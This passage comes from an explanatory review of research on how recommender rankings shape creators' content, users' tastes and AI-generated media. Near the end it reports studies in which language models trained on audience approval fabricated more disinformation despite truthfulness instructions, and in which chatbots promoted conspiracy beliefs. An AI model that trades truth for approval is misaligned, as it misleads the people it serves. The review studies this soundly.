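In this model, an item with more tricks needs more quality to make up for them. With a tolerance and baseline of 1, an item with 1.2 units of tricks has a quality of 0.2, and one with 1.8 units has a quality of 0.8. Tricks and quality are complements, since a creator who improves an item can sensationalise it more. So we should expect clickbait on good articles, and it doesn't show that the publisher has stopped caring about them.

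Immorlica and colleagues proved that this positive relationship between quality and tricks holds in every equilibrium when all users have the same tolerance and tricks cost creators something. If tolerance varies, it holds among items aimed at the same group but can fail across groups. For example, an item with a quality of 0.5 aimed at users with a tolerance of 2 has 3 units of tricks, which brings those users down to zero utility, while an item with a quality of 1 aimed at users with a tolerance of 1 has only 2 units.

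### The Twitter check

Immorlica and colleagues tested the prediction with data from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an audit of Twitter in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each participant's algorithmic feed. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's API to collect the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet and rated, on a five-point scale, how angry its author seemed. The data contain 1,730 sets of answers from 806 participants, many of whom took part more than once. Immorlica and colleagues incorrectly describe these as 1,730 participants.

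They used the number of likes to stand in for quality and perceived anger to stand in for tricks, and calculated rank correlations between the two. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that angrier tweets always had more likes, and 0 would mean no tendency either way.

| Tweets | Algorithmic feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| Political | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Not political | 0.048 | 0.004 |

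The correlations are all positive but weak, and the one for non-political tweets in the chronological feed is indistinguishable from zero. In the algorithmic feed, the correlation is higher for all tweets together than for political or non-political tweets alone, probably in part because political tweets are both angrier and more liked than the rest.

The number of likes is a poor measure of quality here, because it depends heavily on how many people saw the tweet, and likes are one of the things Twitter's ranking rewards. The model predicts that angrier tweets will have more likes, but we'd see the same correlation if anger simply attracted attention and attention brought likes, even if nobody put more work into angry tweets. Immorlica and colleagues report that likes also correlate positively with many other emotions, including pleasant ones. This makes the simpler explanation more likely,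 since a cheerful tone isn't much of a trick.

A person's own likes are better evidence of what they value than a post's total likes from the public. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the Stanford HAI article, compared people's stated values, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts they engaged with. The average rank correlation for posts they had liked was 0.25 among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans. Posts with many likes from the public matched participants' values less well, and Immorlica and colleagues used those public totals.

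Perceived anger is a somewhat better stand-in for tricks, at least in politics. Milli, Carroll and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. Political tweets in the algorithmic feed were much angrier than those in the chronological feed, and participants wanted them slightly less, with an average of 0.47 compared with 0.52 on a scale from −1 ("no") to 1 ("yes"). But readers don't object to all anger. Re-ranking the tweets by these answers made hostility towards the reader's own political side less common, but left hostility towards the other side at about the same level. Some readers may come to Twitter partly to see anger at the other side.

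The Twitter check therefore adds little support for the model. A better test would need to measure the effort behind each post, such as time spent reporting or fact-checking, and the use of tricks that readers regret falling for.

### When engagement ranking lowers engagement

When the catalogue is fixed, no ranking produces more engagement than engagement ranking, because it shows each user the most engaging item they will accept. If all users have the same tolerance for tricks, it still produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking after creators adapt their content. In the worked example where tricks take creators no effort, average engagement per user is 2.33 under engagement ranking and 0.67 under quality ranking.

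This can reverse when users differ in tolerance. Suppose tricks are free and the baseline utility is still 1, but half of users have almost no tolerance for tricks and the other half have a tolerance of 0.5. Immorlica and colleagues' formulas give an equilibrium in which each of two creators effectively tosses a coin to choose which group to target. A creator targeting the intolerant group makes an item with almost no tricks and a quality between 0 and 0.5. A creator targeting the tolerant group makes an item with at least 0.5 units of tricks and a quality of at most 0.25.

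| Users on the platform | Engagement ranking | Quality ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Only the intolerant group | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Only the tolerant group | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Half of each | 0.41 | 0.67 |

When the platform has both tolerant and intolerant users, engagement ranking produces less engagement than it would with either group alone. A creator who aims at one group faces no competition for that group half the time, so creators gain less from high quality, and average consumed quality drops to about 0.2. A quarter of the time, both creators aim at the tolerant group, so intolerant users find nothing they will accept, and they leave. Under quality ranking, every user accepts every item, so both creators compete for the whole audience.

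Immorlica and colleagues proved the reversal for two creators, tricks that take no effort, and a large number of user groups with suitably spaced tolerances for tricks. Their simulations suggest that two groups are enough. The spacing matters because creators could get a lot of engagement from extremely tolerant users with tricks alone, and engagement ranking might then come out ahead. The reversal is less of a concern for a platform whose users mostly agree about clickbait than for one where some users find it funny and others close the app.

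### When it beats random recommendation

If all users have the same tolerance, engagement ranking never gives them higher utility than random recommendation in this model. Random recommendation is strictly better when the baseline utility is above zero, and otherwise both give users zero utility.

With two groups of users, either engagement ranking or random recommendation can give users more utility. In a version of the model based on watch time, Immorlica and colleagues found cases where engagement ranking does better. These cases require the groups' tolerances for tricks to be fairly close, while random recommendation does better in cases where they are far apart. Part of engagement ranking's advantage probably comes from tolerant users sometimes seeing items made for less tolerant people, which have fewer tricks than the tolerant users would accept. The advantage also depends on the watch-time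 version giving more weight to tolerant users' utility. In the two-group example above, which doesn't have this extra weight, average utility is about 0.17 under engagement ranking and 1 under random recommendation.

The high score for random recommendation depends on the assumption that effortless posts give viewers a utility of 1. That may be reasonable for holiday photographs from friends, but not for investigative journalism or feature films. In Chen and colleagues' model, quality comes only from effort, and a viewer's gain from an item is its quality multiplied by how much they value quality, minus the value of the attention it takes. If the platform recommended items at random, creators would have no reason to make an effort, and every view would leave the viewer worse off.

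Random recommendation also does better in Immorlica and colleagues' model than it would on a real platform, because the model assumes that all users like the same kind of quality. In practice, people who like jazz would get football highlights, and everyone would get spam. The comparison is a useful warning that engagement ranking can eliminate everything users gain from a platform, but it isn't a good argument for recommending content at random.

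### How the weights change creators' effort

Some of the actions in a platform's ranking formula are much easier to provoke than others. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, model how the weights affect the effort creators put into each. Two creators compete for one user, and one creator's item is truly better. Creators can't change how good their items are, but they can spend effort on getting the user to click, like or share. Three properties of each action matter:

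- its value-faithfulness, which is how much more likely the user is to take the action on the better item
- its noise, meaning the error in the platform's predictions of that action
- its strategy-robustness, which measures how costly it is for creators to provoke

In equilibrium, each creator's effort on an action is

effort = f × weight ÷ robustness

where f is high when a small change in score is likely to decide who ranks first. If likes are four times as hard to provoke as clicks and have the same weight, creators put four times as much effort into clicks. If the platform doubles the weight on clicks and f stays about the same, the effort on clicks doubles too.

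Both creators make the same effort, so the ranking is the same as if neither had tried. The best weight for users on each action is therefore proportional to the action's value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its prediction error. An action that is twice as faithful as another but has four times the variance should get half the weight.

Creators would prefer different weights from users, because creators' effort is entirely wasted. If two actions are equally faithful and equally noisy, users do best when the weights are equal, while creators would do better with more weight on the action that is harder to provoke. Creators make little effort when predictions are very noisy, because effort barely changes the result, or when predictions are very precise, because the better item wins anyway. More noise can therefore help or hurt creators.

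This model suggests that a platform acting for its users can ignore how easy an action is to manipulate, but only because effort leaves the item unchanged. Milli, Pierson and Garg point out that this conclusion would fail if effort improved the item. It would also fail if effort made the item worse, as tricks do in Immorlica and colleagues' model.

If the platform in that model gives tricks less weight, creators change their behavior only once the weight falls below a threshold. Suppose tricks take half as much effort as quality, and the platform counts each unit of tricks as only 0.6 units of engagement, perhaps by giving less weight to quote retweets. One unit of effort still produces 1.2 units of engagement through tricks, compared with 1 through quality, so creators behave as before and consumed quality stays at 0.14. If the platform lowers the figure to 0.4, the same effort on tricks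 produces only 0.8 units. Creators then stop using tricks, and users' utility rises from 0.08 to 1.67. If tricks take no effort, lowering the figure has no effect unless it reaches zero. Real creators differ in how much effort they need, so the change would be more gradual, but the example shows why slightly reducing the weight of an easily produced signal might achieve nothing.

Replies seem to deserve less weight than likes. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts people replied to matched their stated values much less well than the posts they liked. The average correlations for replies were −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. They suggest that people often reply to confront views they reject. Yet the code Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. That ratio alone doesn't prove that Twitter gave replies too much weight,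 since rare actions tend to get large weights. The finding is also based on few replies. Only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded was replies, and they had value labels for just 961 actions by 149 people.

Milli, Pierson and Garg tested their formula for users on Facebook links from 2017 with at least 100,000 views in a month, drawn from a dataset of about 70 million links. They assumed that a "love" reaction shows that a user valued a link, and measured the value-faithfulness of every other reaction by its correlation with "love". They compared their weights with a set that ignored noise and with Facebook's weights at the time, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes. Judged by "love" reactions, the top-ranked links had the most value under their own weights. Those links also contained less misinformation and came from more reliable sites, although the formula didn't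 account for either.

The comparison re-ranked links that publishers had already posted, so it measured only the selection effect. Publishers who learned that "love" reactions counted most would presumably start writing to get them, and sentimental stories may draw those reactions as easily as divisive stories draw arguments.

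## What happens when creators, users and the ranking keep adapting?

At an equilibrium, creators have no reason to change their content, but they may never get there. A platform, its users and its creators keep reacting to one another in a loop:

1. The recommender ranks the catalogue and shows each user a few items.
2. Users click, watch or scroll past, and creators see how their own items and their rivals' items did.
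3. Creators revise what they make. Users' tastes may also shift because of what they have just seen.
4. The platform retrains its model on the new data and ranks again.

Dean and colleagues recommend modelling creators, users and the ranking as a coupled dynamical system, in which each has an internal state, such as a user's tastes, that changes in response to what the others do. Such a system can settle into a stable state, but it can also cycle, drift slowly or stay on a path set by early chance events.

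Retraining can cause lock-in even if creators change nothing. A creator who gets little exposure at first generates little data, so the next model has little basis for recommending their work. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes this as a rich-get-richer effect that makes it harder for newcomers to get attention. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated an online shop that regularly retrained its recommender, and found that customers' purchases became more alike with some algorithms. In similar simulations with data from Amazon and the music service Last.fm, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found that consumption became concentrated on fewer items, though this concentration increased more slowly over time.

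### Why creators may never settle

Much of the research on how creators adapt to rankings is about web search, where authors want their pages to rank first for a query. *Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky and Raiber, 2024) gives an example with two authors and three queries. Each author writes one page and decides what share of it to devote to each query. A page's score on a query rises until the share of the page devoted to it reaches 50%, then falls, as it might if the search engine penalised keyword stuffing. The authors take turns revising their pages, each making the best response to the other's current page.

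| | Author A's shares | Author B's shares | Queries won by A | Queries won by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30%, 40%, 0% | 20%, 30%, 50% | 2 | 1 |
| B revises | 30%, 40%, 0% | 40%, 50%, 10% | 0 | 3 |
| A revises | 50%, 30%, 20% | 40%, 50%, 10% | 2 | 1 |
| B revises | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0%, 40%, 30% | 1 | 2 |

The last row is the first with the two authors, and the first and third queries, swapped, so the same moves can repeat forever. The game does have an equilibrium, in which both authors spend half the page on the first query and half on the second. They then tie on all three queries, and neither can do better by changing their page. But the authors don't reach this equilibrium by making their best replies. If the ideal share were above 50%, no stable pair of pages would exist. With at least as many authors as queries, a stable outcome always exists, because the authors can specialise.

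Those creators care only about rank. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) studies creators who also have content they would prefer to make. Suppose two cookery channels can make videos anywhere on a scale from 0 (chatty) to 1 (practical). Viewers want 1, both creators prefer 0, and the platform gives all the exposure to whichever channel is closer to 1. Each creator's payoff is their share of exposure minus 0.8 times the square of their distance from 0.

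Each channel can win all the exposure by being slightly more practical than the other, so both gradually become more practical until one reaches 1. Matching it would give the second channel half the exposure at a cost of 0.8, so that channel drops back to 0 instead. The leader can then drop almost to 0 and still be the more practical of the two. The second channel then moves slightly above it, and the cycle repeats. Viewers get the best videos just before each collapse and the worst ones just after it.

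In Madmon and colleagues' simulations with two publishers, most runs under this winner-takes-all rule cycled in this way. When the ranking divided exposure more gradually, using the softmax formula, every run settled. A fairly sharp softmax also served users better in the long run than winner-takes-all did, because content quality never collapsed. But the researchers also found a case in which softmax allows an endless cycle.

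They proved that creators always settle under a linear rule, where exposure rises in proportion to a creator's lead in relevance. In the cookery example, both channels would stop at about 0.38. But stability alone has little value. If the platform split exposure equally whatever the channels did, both would stay at 0.

Winner-takes-all can also be stable if creators can't make small adjustments. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2018) models creators who choose only a topic, and how well each creator writes on each topic is fixed. If they change topic one at a time, and only when it benefits them, they always stop eventually. They can't get into a race like the one between the cookery channels, because they have no way to go slightly further than a rival. This suggests that creators' subjects could settle while their headlines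 and thumbnails, which are easy to adjust, keep changing.

Acharya and colleagues tested a simple adjustment rule on their engagement game. Simulated creators checked in random order whether another feature would bring them more engagement, and switched if it would. The researchers ran 360 simulations for each ranking, with between 2 and 100 creators and with user tastes from MovieLens.

| Ranking | Runs that settled |
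|---|---|
| Softmax over all creators, temperature 0.1 to 100 | 360 |
| Softmax over all creators, temperature 0.01 | 342 |
| Best match only | 269 |
| Softmax over each user's 10 best matches, temperature 0.1 | 147 |

The last figure overstates how well the cut-off works. In 90 of those runs, the cut-off excluded nobody because there were only ten creators or fewer. Of the other 270, only 57 settled. Greedier rankings also gave users more of what they liked, so a platform may have to choose between good matches and a stable catalogue.

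These creators know exactly what everyone else is making and how the ranking will respond. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2024) assumes only that creators' choices do about as well over time as sticking with the best single choice would have done. It identifies a broad family of ranking functions under which such creators always reach a stable state.

### Copying whatever ranked first

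Real authors seldom know the ranking formula, but they can see which page came first. Oren Kurland, Moshe Tennenholtz and colleagues at the Technion in Israel have studied how authors respond to this information in classroom competitions. Students write a short document for a query, see how a hidden ranking function ordered everyone's documents, and revise theirs for the next round. In the first competition, in 2017, students tended to imitate previous winners. The researchers also proved that imitating winners is a reasonable strategy for authors who don't know the formula.

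In *Driving the Herd*, Goren and Tennenholtz (2021) asked whether a search engine could use this habit to push authors towards a chosen kind of content. They ran 240 competitions of five rounds each with 100 students, who earned bonus points towards their course grades for ranking well. Each competition had two students, along with stand-ins who replayed documents from the 2017 competition. In 150 of the competitions, the researchers put a document of their own at the top of every ranking, regardless of its real score.

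| Document planted at the top | How students' documents changed |
|---|---|
| Covers only one part of the topic | Moved towards that part |
| Contains the query words but is irrelevant | Became much less relevant |
| Relevant, about 30 words long | Became much shorter for four rounds, then slightly longer |
| Relevant, without the query words | Lost query words, then regained some |

For example, one planted document for the query "barbados" used the name Bimshire for the island throughout. The students were taking a course on search and knew that search engines look for query words, but they still removed those words. This is herding, in which people set aside what they know and copy others who seem successful.

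The changes in length and query words began to reverse in the last round or two. Students who copied the planted document had little success, because the hidden ranking function rewarded query words and didn't particularly reward short documents. Authors who get quick feedback may therefore stop imitating an arbitrary winner, but this correction can't happen if the ranking function itself has the bias.

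In another 60 competitions, Goren and Tennenholtz planted no documents and instead used a ranking function biased towards one part of the topic. Documents moved towards that part even more than they did with planting, according to an automated measure of similarity. But human judges found a significant difference in relevance between the favoured part and another part of the topic only when the researchers planted documents. The automated measure used word patterns much like those the biased function rewarded, so students may have picked up the vocabulary without covering the subject much better.

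Goren and Tennenholtz don't expect search engines to do this deliberately. They worry more about accidental ranking biases and about publishers who get a document to the top to influence what others write. The students also had no readers to lose, so they had less reason than a real publisher to stay relevant.

Nachimovsky and Raiber tested imitation again without planting anything, this time with 84 students, ten rounds and three queries per topic. Documents that lost for at least four rounds and then won had gradually become more like the winners, but this is partly because the analysis included only documents that went on to win. Students' documents overall were also more like the previous round's winners than its losers. But only 847 of the 2,520 documents were unique, so some of that similarity may come from winners who resubmitted the same text. The students' prompts to AI tools are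 more direct evidence of imitation, since 24 of the 44 collected included at least one winning document from the previous round.

Students who could use AI tools wrote documents that were less alike. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, had language models do all the writing in competitions of 30 games, each with 30 rounds and four or five players. But the models reduced the variety of documents more than students had in an earlier competition, even though the instructions discouraged copying. The choice of language model affected the results more than the choice of ranking function.

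These findings don't necessarily conflict. In Nachimovsky and Raiber's study, students wrote their own prompts and could edit the results. In each of Mordo and colleagues' competitions, all the players were copies of one small model with different personas, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. Some of the lost variety may come from having one model write everything rather than from competition for rank.

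*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that competitors have imitated winners in contests among people, among language models and between the two. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025), the best language-model bots did well against students. *RLRF* (2025) trains language models on the rankings from competitions to do better in later ones.

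### When users' tastes change too

In all these models and competitions, users' tastes stay fixed. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) lets tastes and content change together. As in the exposure game, a vector of length 1 represents each user and each creator. Users' tastes move slightly towards content they are shown and like, and away from content they are shown and dislike. Creators move towards users who were shown their work and liked it, and away from those who disliked it.

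Suppose a user and a creator are 60 degrees apart. The user likes the creator's content because the angle is less than 90 degrees. At the rates used in Lin and colleagues' simulations, one recommendation turns the user by 2.4 degrees and the creator by 4.7, leaving them about 53 degrees apart. If they start 120 degrees apart, one recommendation pushes them to about 127. Over many rounds, pairs that start less than 90 degrees apart come to point the same way, while those that start more than 90 degrees apart end up pointing in opposite directions.

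Lin and colleagues proved that, from almost any starting point, all users and creators eventually end up in one cluster or in two exactly opposite ones, and stay there. The proof assumes that:

- every creator always has at least some minimum chance of being shown to every user
- everything a user likes or dislikes has at least some minimum effect on their taste
- users' tastes don't change too fast, and creators change at most half as fast as users.

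The theorem doesn't predict how long this takes. The proof shows that from almost any state, some sequence of recommendations leads to polarisation, and that the system will eventually follow such a sequence. With the 50 creators and 100 users in the simulations, the proof guarantees only about a 1 in 10²⁵⁷ chance that a given round follows the sequence. The simulations are better evidence that polarisation can happen quickly, since nearly all of them polarised within 1,000 rounds, even though they broke some of the theorem's conditions.

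Some common ways of adding variety don't prevent polarisation. Showing some items at random guarantees every creator a chance of being shown to every user, which is one of the conditions for polarisation. A bonus for varied recommendations also leaves every creator with that chance. Limiting each user to the creators who match them best does help, and many platforms already do this to save computation. In the results below, the polarisation score is 1 when all creators are identical or exact opposites.

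| Creators eligible for each user | Polarisation score | Variety within a user's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

Creators placed at random, as they were at the start, would score about 0.27 on average. Showing users only their best match therefore preserved almost all the original variety across the platform, but each user saw only one kind of content. Measuring variety only within users' feeds would be misleading, because variety within feeds was highest when the platform was completely polarised.

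As in the exposure game, more exploration leads to less varied content, but here it does so because creators who reach the same users move in the same direction. That both models agree gives the result some support, though both assume that the recommender already knows everyone's tastes.

The idea that people move towards the opposite of what they dislike makes some sense in politics, but less for cookery or jazz, which have no natural opposite. People may also have interests that recommendations barely affect, and when Lin and colleagues fixed some of the users' features, the system polarised less. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) adds social ties, so users are also influenced by what their contacts share. In that model, balancing variety with personalisation does counteract polarisation, so Lin and colleagues' results aren't a good reason for a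 platform to stop trying to vary its feeds.

### Better matches, fewer posts

Creators can also change how much they make. In a model by Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, each creator sticks to one niche and chooses only how often to post. Their share of a user's attention depends on how much they post and how well they match that user:

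share = posts × exp(β × match) ÷ the same quantity added up over all creators

A higher β means that the ranking depends more on match and explores less.

Suppose two creators compete for attention worth 100 units, and each post costs 1 unit. Users rate the first creator's posts 0.8 and the second's 0.4. In equilibrium, both creators post the same amount, which depends on how much extra weight the ranking gives the higher-rated creator's posts.

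| Weight on the better match | Posts by each creator | Total posts | Average rating of posts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25 | 50 | 0.60 |
| 3 times | 18.75 | 37.5 | 0.70 |
| 9 times | 9 | 18 | 0.76 |

When the ranking strongly favours the first creator, the second gains little by posting more, and the first doesn't need to. Yao and colleagues proved that when all users have the same tastes, a higher β always raises satisfaction and, beyond some point, always lowers the total number of posts. Their simulations with 200 creators and 1,000 varied users showed the same pattern.

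This model always has exactly one equilibrium, and creators can reach it with fairly simple learning rules. The cookery channels never settled because a tiny change could win the whole audience, whereas in this model one more post brings only slightly more exposure.

Real creators probably adjust their output much less than those in Yao and colleagues' simulations, where doubling all the attention on the platform would lead creators to post about 59% more. In the field experiment on small video creators, doubling exposure raised uploads by about 3% over two weeks. In the model, more posts are also good for the platform in the long run. That is plausible for a new platform short of content, but a platform that already has far more than anyone can watch might lose nothing if creators posted less.

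### How quickly does each side change?

A round in these models has no set length in real time, and it matters which party adapts fastest. A platform can change its formula overnight. Users react to a new feed at once, but their tastes and habits may take much longer to change. In the field experiments, creators changed how much they posted within two weeks. The French newspapers took about four months to make more video, if they were responding to Instagram's change. A platform that revises its ranking every few months may therefore never see how creators would have settled under any one version.

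Slow changes in users can also mislead a platform. Dean and colleagues give a simple model in which watch time is video quality multiplied by the user's attention span, and each day's attention span is half the previous day's plus the previous day's video quality. If quality has long been 1, attention span and watch time are both 2. If quality then drops to 0.5, watch time falls to 1 on the first day and keeps falling towards 0.5 as attention span shrinks, so a one-day test would measure only two thirds of the eventual loss.

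Long-run patterns are hard to observe on live platforms. Mordo and colleagues note that web pages change for many reasons besides ranking, and they call ranking's effect on what publishers write an open question. Yao and colleagues report that when Instagram sent more traffic to popular creators, engagement from less prominent creators often fell. This fits a rich-get-richer pattern, but a non-disclosure agreement covers the details, so outsiders can't check them.

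Lin and colleagues suggest that real platforms are less polarised than their theorem predicts because rankings exclude poor matches and because recommendations don't change some features of users, such as age. Both explanations are plausible, but we'd also expect less polarisation if recommendations didn't change people's tastes much.

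## What changes when AI makes content almost free to produce?

What creators make depends on both what the ranking rewards and what they can produce. A newspaper that learns video does well still needs people who can film and edit. Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, music or video on request, reduces the money, skill and time a creator needs to make what the ranking rewards.

*After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) reports that Zou's video team used to take five days to make a five-minute animated science video. In autumn 2026, creators began asking language models to write programs that draw every frame, and the team can now make three to five videos a day while checking each one. Without the checks, it can make twenty a day, a hundred times the old rate. These figures are the team's own and cover only one format.

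Creators who produce faster can also learn faster. Suppose a new style of opening draws 35% more views. Views vary so much between videos that a creator might need about 400 videos in each style to detect the difference reliably (if the logarithm of views has a standard deviation of 1.5). Making those 800 videos would take about 15 years at one a week, but only 40 days at twenty a day. Creators could therefore start responding to small differences in reward that they would never have noticed before, including some that nobody at the platform intended.

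### How much content is AI-made?

AI's share of uploads can be very different from its share of what people watch or hear. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer, a French music streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days, these make up more than half of all new tracks, yet AI tracks get only 1–3% of streams. Since 2025, Deezer has kept tracks it identifies as AI-generated out of its recommendations, which probably explains part of the gap.

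Many people who upload AI tracks may not care whether they are recommended. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning they were faked to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine streams of AI tracks make up less than half a percent of all streams. Fake streams don't depend on recommendations, which may be one reason uploads kept rising after Deezer stopped recommending AI tracks.

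AI music does reach ordinary listeners. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that, of about 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. But AI tracks could be rare and still produce a similar figure. If each song in a library of 400 had a 0.2% chance of being AI-generated, 55% of such libraries would contain at least one. Deezer also sells its detection software, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

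In late 2025, Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software, found that low-quality AI videos made up more than 20% of what YouTube showed to new viewers, according to *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026). A new account has no viewing history, so the figure may not apply to regular users. Among 15,000 of the most popular channels, Kapwing found 278 that posted only AI-generated videos, and these channels had more than 63 billion views in total.

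### More videos, but no more views

*Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how AI content does under a recommender. It covers the "Local Life" channel of a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. The platform introduced its own AI video tool there in early 2024. Between June 2024 and May 2025, about 35% of the channel's active creators used the tool, and videos made with it were about 30% of uploads.

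Shi and colleagues took 2,497 creators who first used the AI tool in late March 2025 and paired each with a similar creator who hadn't used it. In April and May, the AI users typically uploaded four more videos than the creators they were paired with, a large difference given that both groups had averaged about eight and a half uploads in the previous 60 days. But the two groups got about the same total views, whether they counted completed views or views of at least seven seconds.

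Viewers liked the AI videos less. In 47,288 matched pairs of viewings, the share that lasted at least seven seconds (or to the end of a shorter video) was 7.6 percentage points lower for AI videos, and the share watched to the end was 2.7 points lower. The second figure may understate how much less people liked them, because AI videos on the channel averaged 21 seconds and other videos 41, and shorter videos are easier to finish.

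In a study by Shi and colleagues, creators who tried an AI video tool posted more than the creators they were compared with but got no more views in total, so if they gained anything, it was probably saved effort. This supports a weaker claim than the study's conclusion that creators may maximise engagement by mass-producing AI videos. The AI users may also have been planning to post more anyway, and in the two weeks before the adoption period they had already uploaded 7.2 videos on average, compared with 6.0 for the other group. Both groups averaged only about 15 followers, so the comparison provides little evidence about professionals.

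The recommender also gave AI videos less exposure. Over 31 days, an AI video typically received 59 fewer impressions than a matched video made without the tool. When AI uploads rose, new AI videos tended to get less exposure over the following days, and more of them got ten views or fewer. Human-made videos showed no such pattern. This timing doesn't prove that the extra uploads caused the fall, but we'd expect the same pattern from a ranking that predicts how long people will watch. Such a ranking would demote videos that people abandon early, even without a rule about AI. The share of videos that people watched properly was also about the same whether AI uploads were high or low.

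The design of the ranking also affected how many AI videos users saw. Shi and colleagues compared similar users under two versions of the recommender. The version driven by feedback from the whole population showed fewer AI videos than the one driven by each user's own feedback.

All these comparisons count a video as AI-made only if it came from the platform's tool. When the researchers ran a commercial AI detector on a sample, it flagged 69% of the labelled videos and 24% of the unlabelled ones. They take this as a sign that most unlabelled videos are human-made. But if the detector raised no false alarms and caught videos from other tools as often as it caught labelled ones, about 35% of the unlabelled videos would be AI-made, and the channel's true AI share would be about 54%. If all the flags on unlabelled videos were false alarms, the channel's AI share would be 30%.

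### Training a model to win approval

The creators on the Chinese platform still chose what to post. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) removed that step and trained language models directly on an audience's approval. In their social media task, two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each wrote two posts per news article, and 20 simulated readers chose between the two posts. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all the readers, using a different life story for each.

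El and Zou then trained each model further on its winning posts. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the readers' reasons. The researchers tested the trained models on 1,024 new articles and used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to detect disinformation.

| Model and training | Win rate against the untrained model | Disinformation before | Disinformation after |
|---|---|---|---|
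| Qwen, winning posts | 55.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen, winning posts and reasons | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, winning posts | 52.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama, winning posts and reasons | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The second row, which the abstract highlights, shows a 7.5% rise in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation. Disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. In one of these posts, a trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article it drew on had reported at least 78. The models had instructions to stay truthful. Llama, however, won more approval while producing less disinformation.

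El and Zou ran the same experiment with election statements and sales pitches. Election disinformation rose by about a quarter in both models, and populist language and misleading sales claims rose too. They then repeated all the experiments with simulated people described only by traits such as age, education and income. The models again won more approval, and populism and misleading sales claims rose again, but on average election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. How much harm the training does therefore depends a lot on the simulated audience.

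The disinformation figures also depend on the detector's accuracy. Human checks agreed with the detector on 18 of 20 social media posts, but an error rate of one in ten would be larger than the change it was used to measure. El and Zou compared the trained models with models without this training, but not with a control model trained on randomly chosen posts. Some of the extra fabrication might therefore come from further training of any kind, regardless of what the audience preferred.

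In the one test with real people, participants compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. So a model can learn from a simulated audience how to appeal to a real one. The test didn't cover news posts or measure whether people would still like a description after discovering it was false. El and Zou note that real users have outside knowledge and may punish fabrication.

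It isn't safe to assume that true AI-generated content will persuade people more than false content. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for the truth in experiments with real participants. Chatbots could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, though later corrections reversed the increase. Participants rated the chatbots that promoted conspiracies as more informative. Simulated readers may also be poor guides to which falsehoods people accept. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), GPT-5.1's simulated answers about believing and sharing misinformation correlated only weakly to moderately with real survey answers (0.10 to 0.43).

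No direct replication of El and Zou's experiment seems to exist yet, and related work is mixed on whether dishonesty helps. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studied AI agents that bid against one another. Giving them explicit permission to deceive made their bids more deceptive without helping them win. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) attributes misalignment to rewarding a model for changing people's beliefs without specifying how it should do so. A ranking that rewards replies also doesn't specify how to get them.

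### When do human creators leave?

Zhang (2024), in *The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms*, uses a simple supply-and-demand model. Human creators supply α + βp items, where p is the payment per item and α is what they would make without pay. AI creators supply any amount once the payment covers their cost, which is close to zero. Zhang concludes that supply becomes infinite and the market has no equilibrium. Economists would usually say instead that the payment falls to the AI creators' cost and AI creators fill whatever demand is left. Human output then falls to α, leaving only what people create for pleasure.

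That result assumes that viewers don't care who made an item. Yao and colleagues' model of how often creators post can include a preference for human work. In a version of the earlier example, a human whose posts still cost 1 each competes with an AI creator whose posts cost 0.1 each for attention worth 100 units. The ranking gives each human post three times the weight of an AI post because viewers prefer it. In equilibrium, the human makes about 18 posts and the AI creator about 178, which gives the AI creator 91% of the catalogue and 77% of the attention.

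The human's fate depends on how many such rivals there are:

| Human creator's situation | Share of attention, one AI rival | Share of attention, very many AI rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Posts get 3 times the weight | 23% | 0% (leaves) |
| Moves to a niche where posts get 20 times the weight | 67% | 50% |
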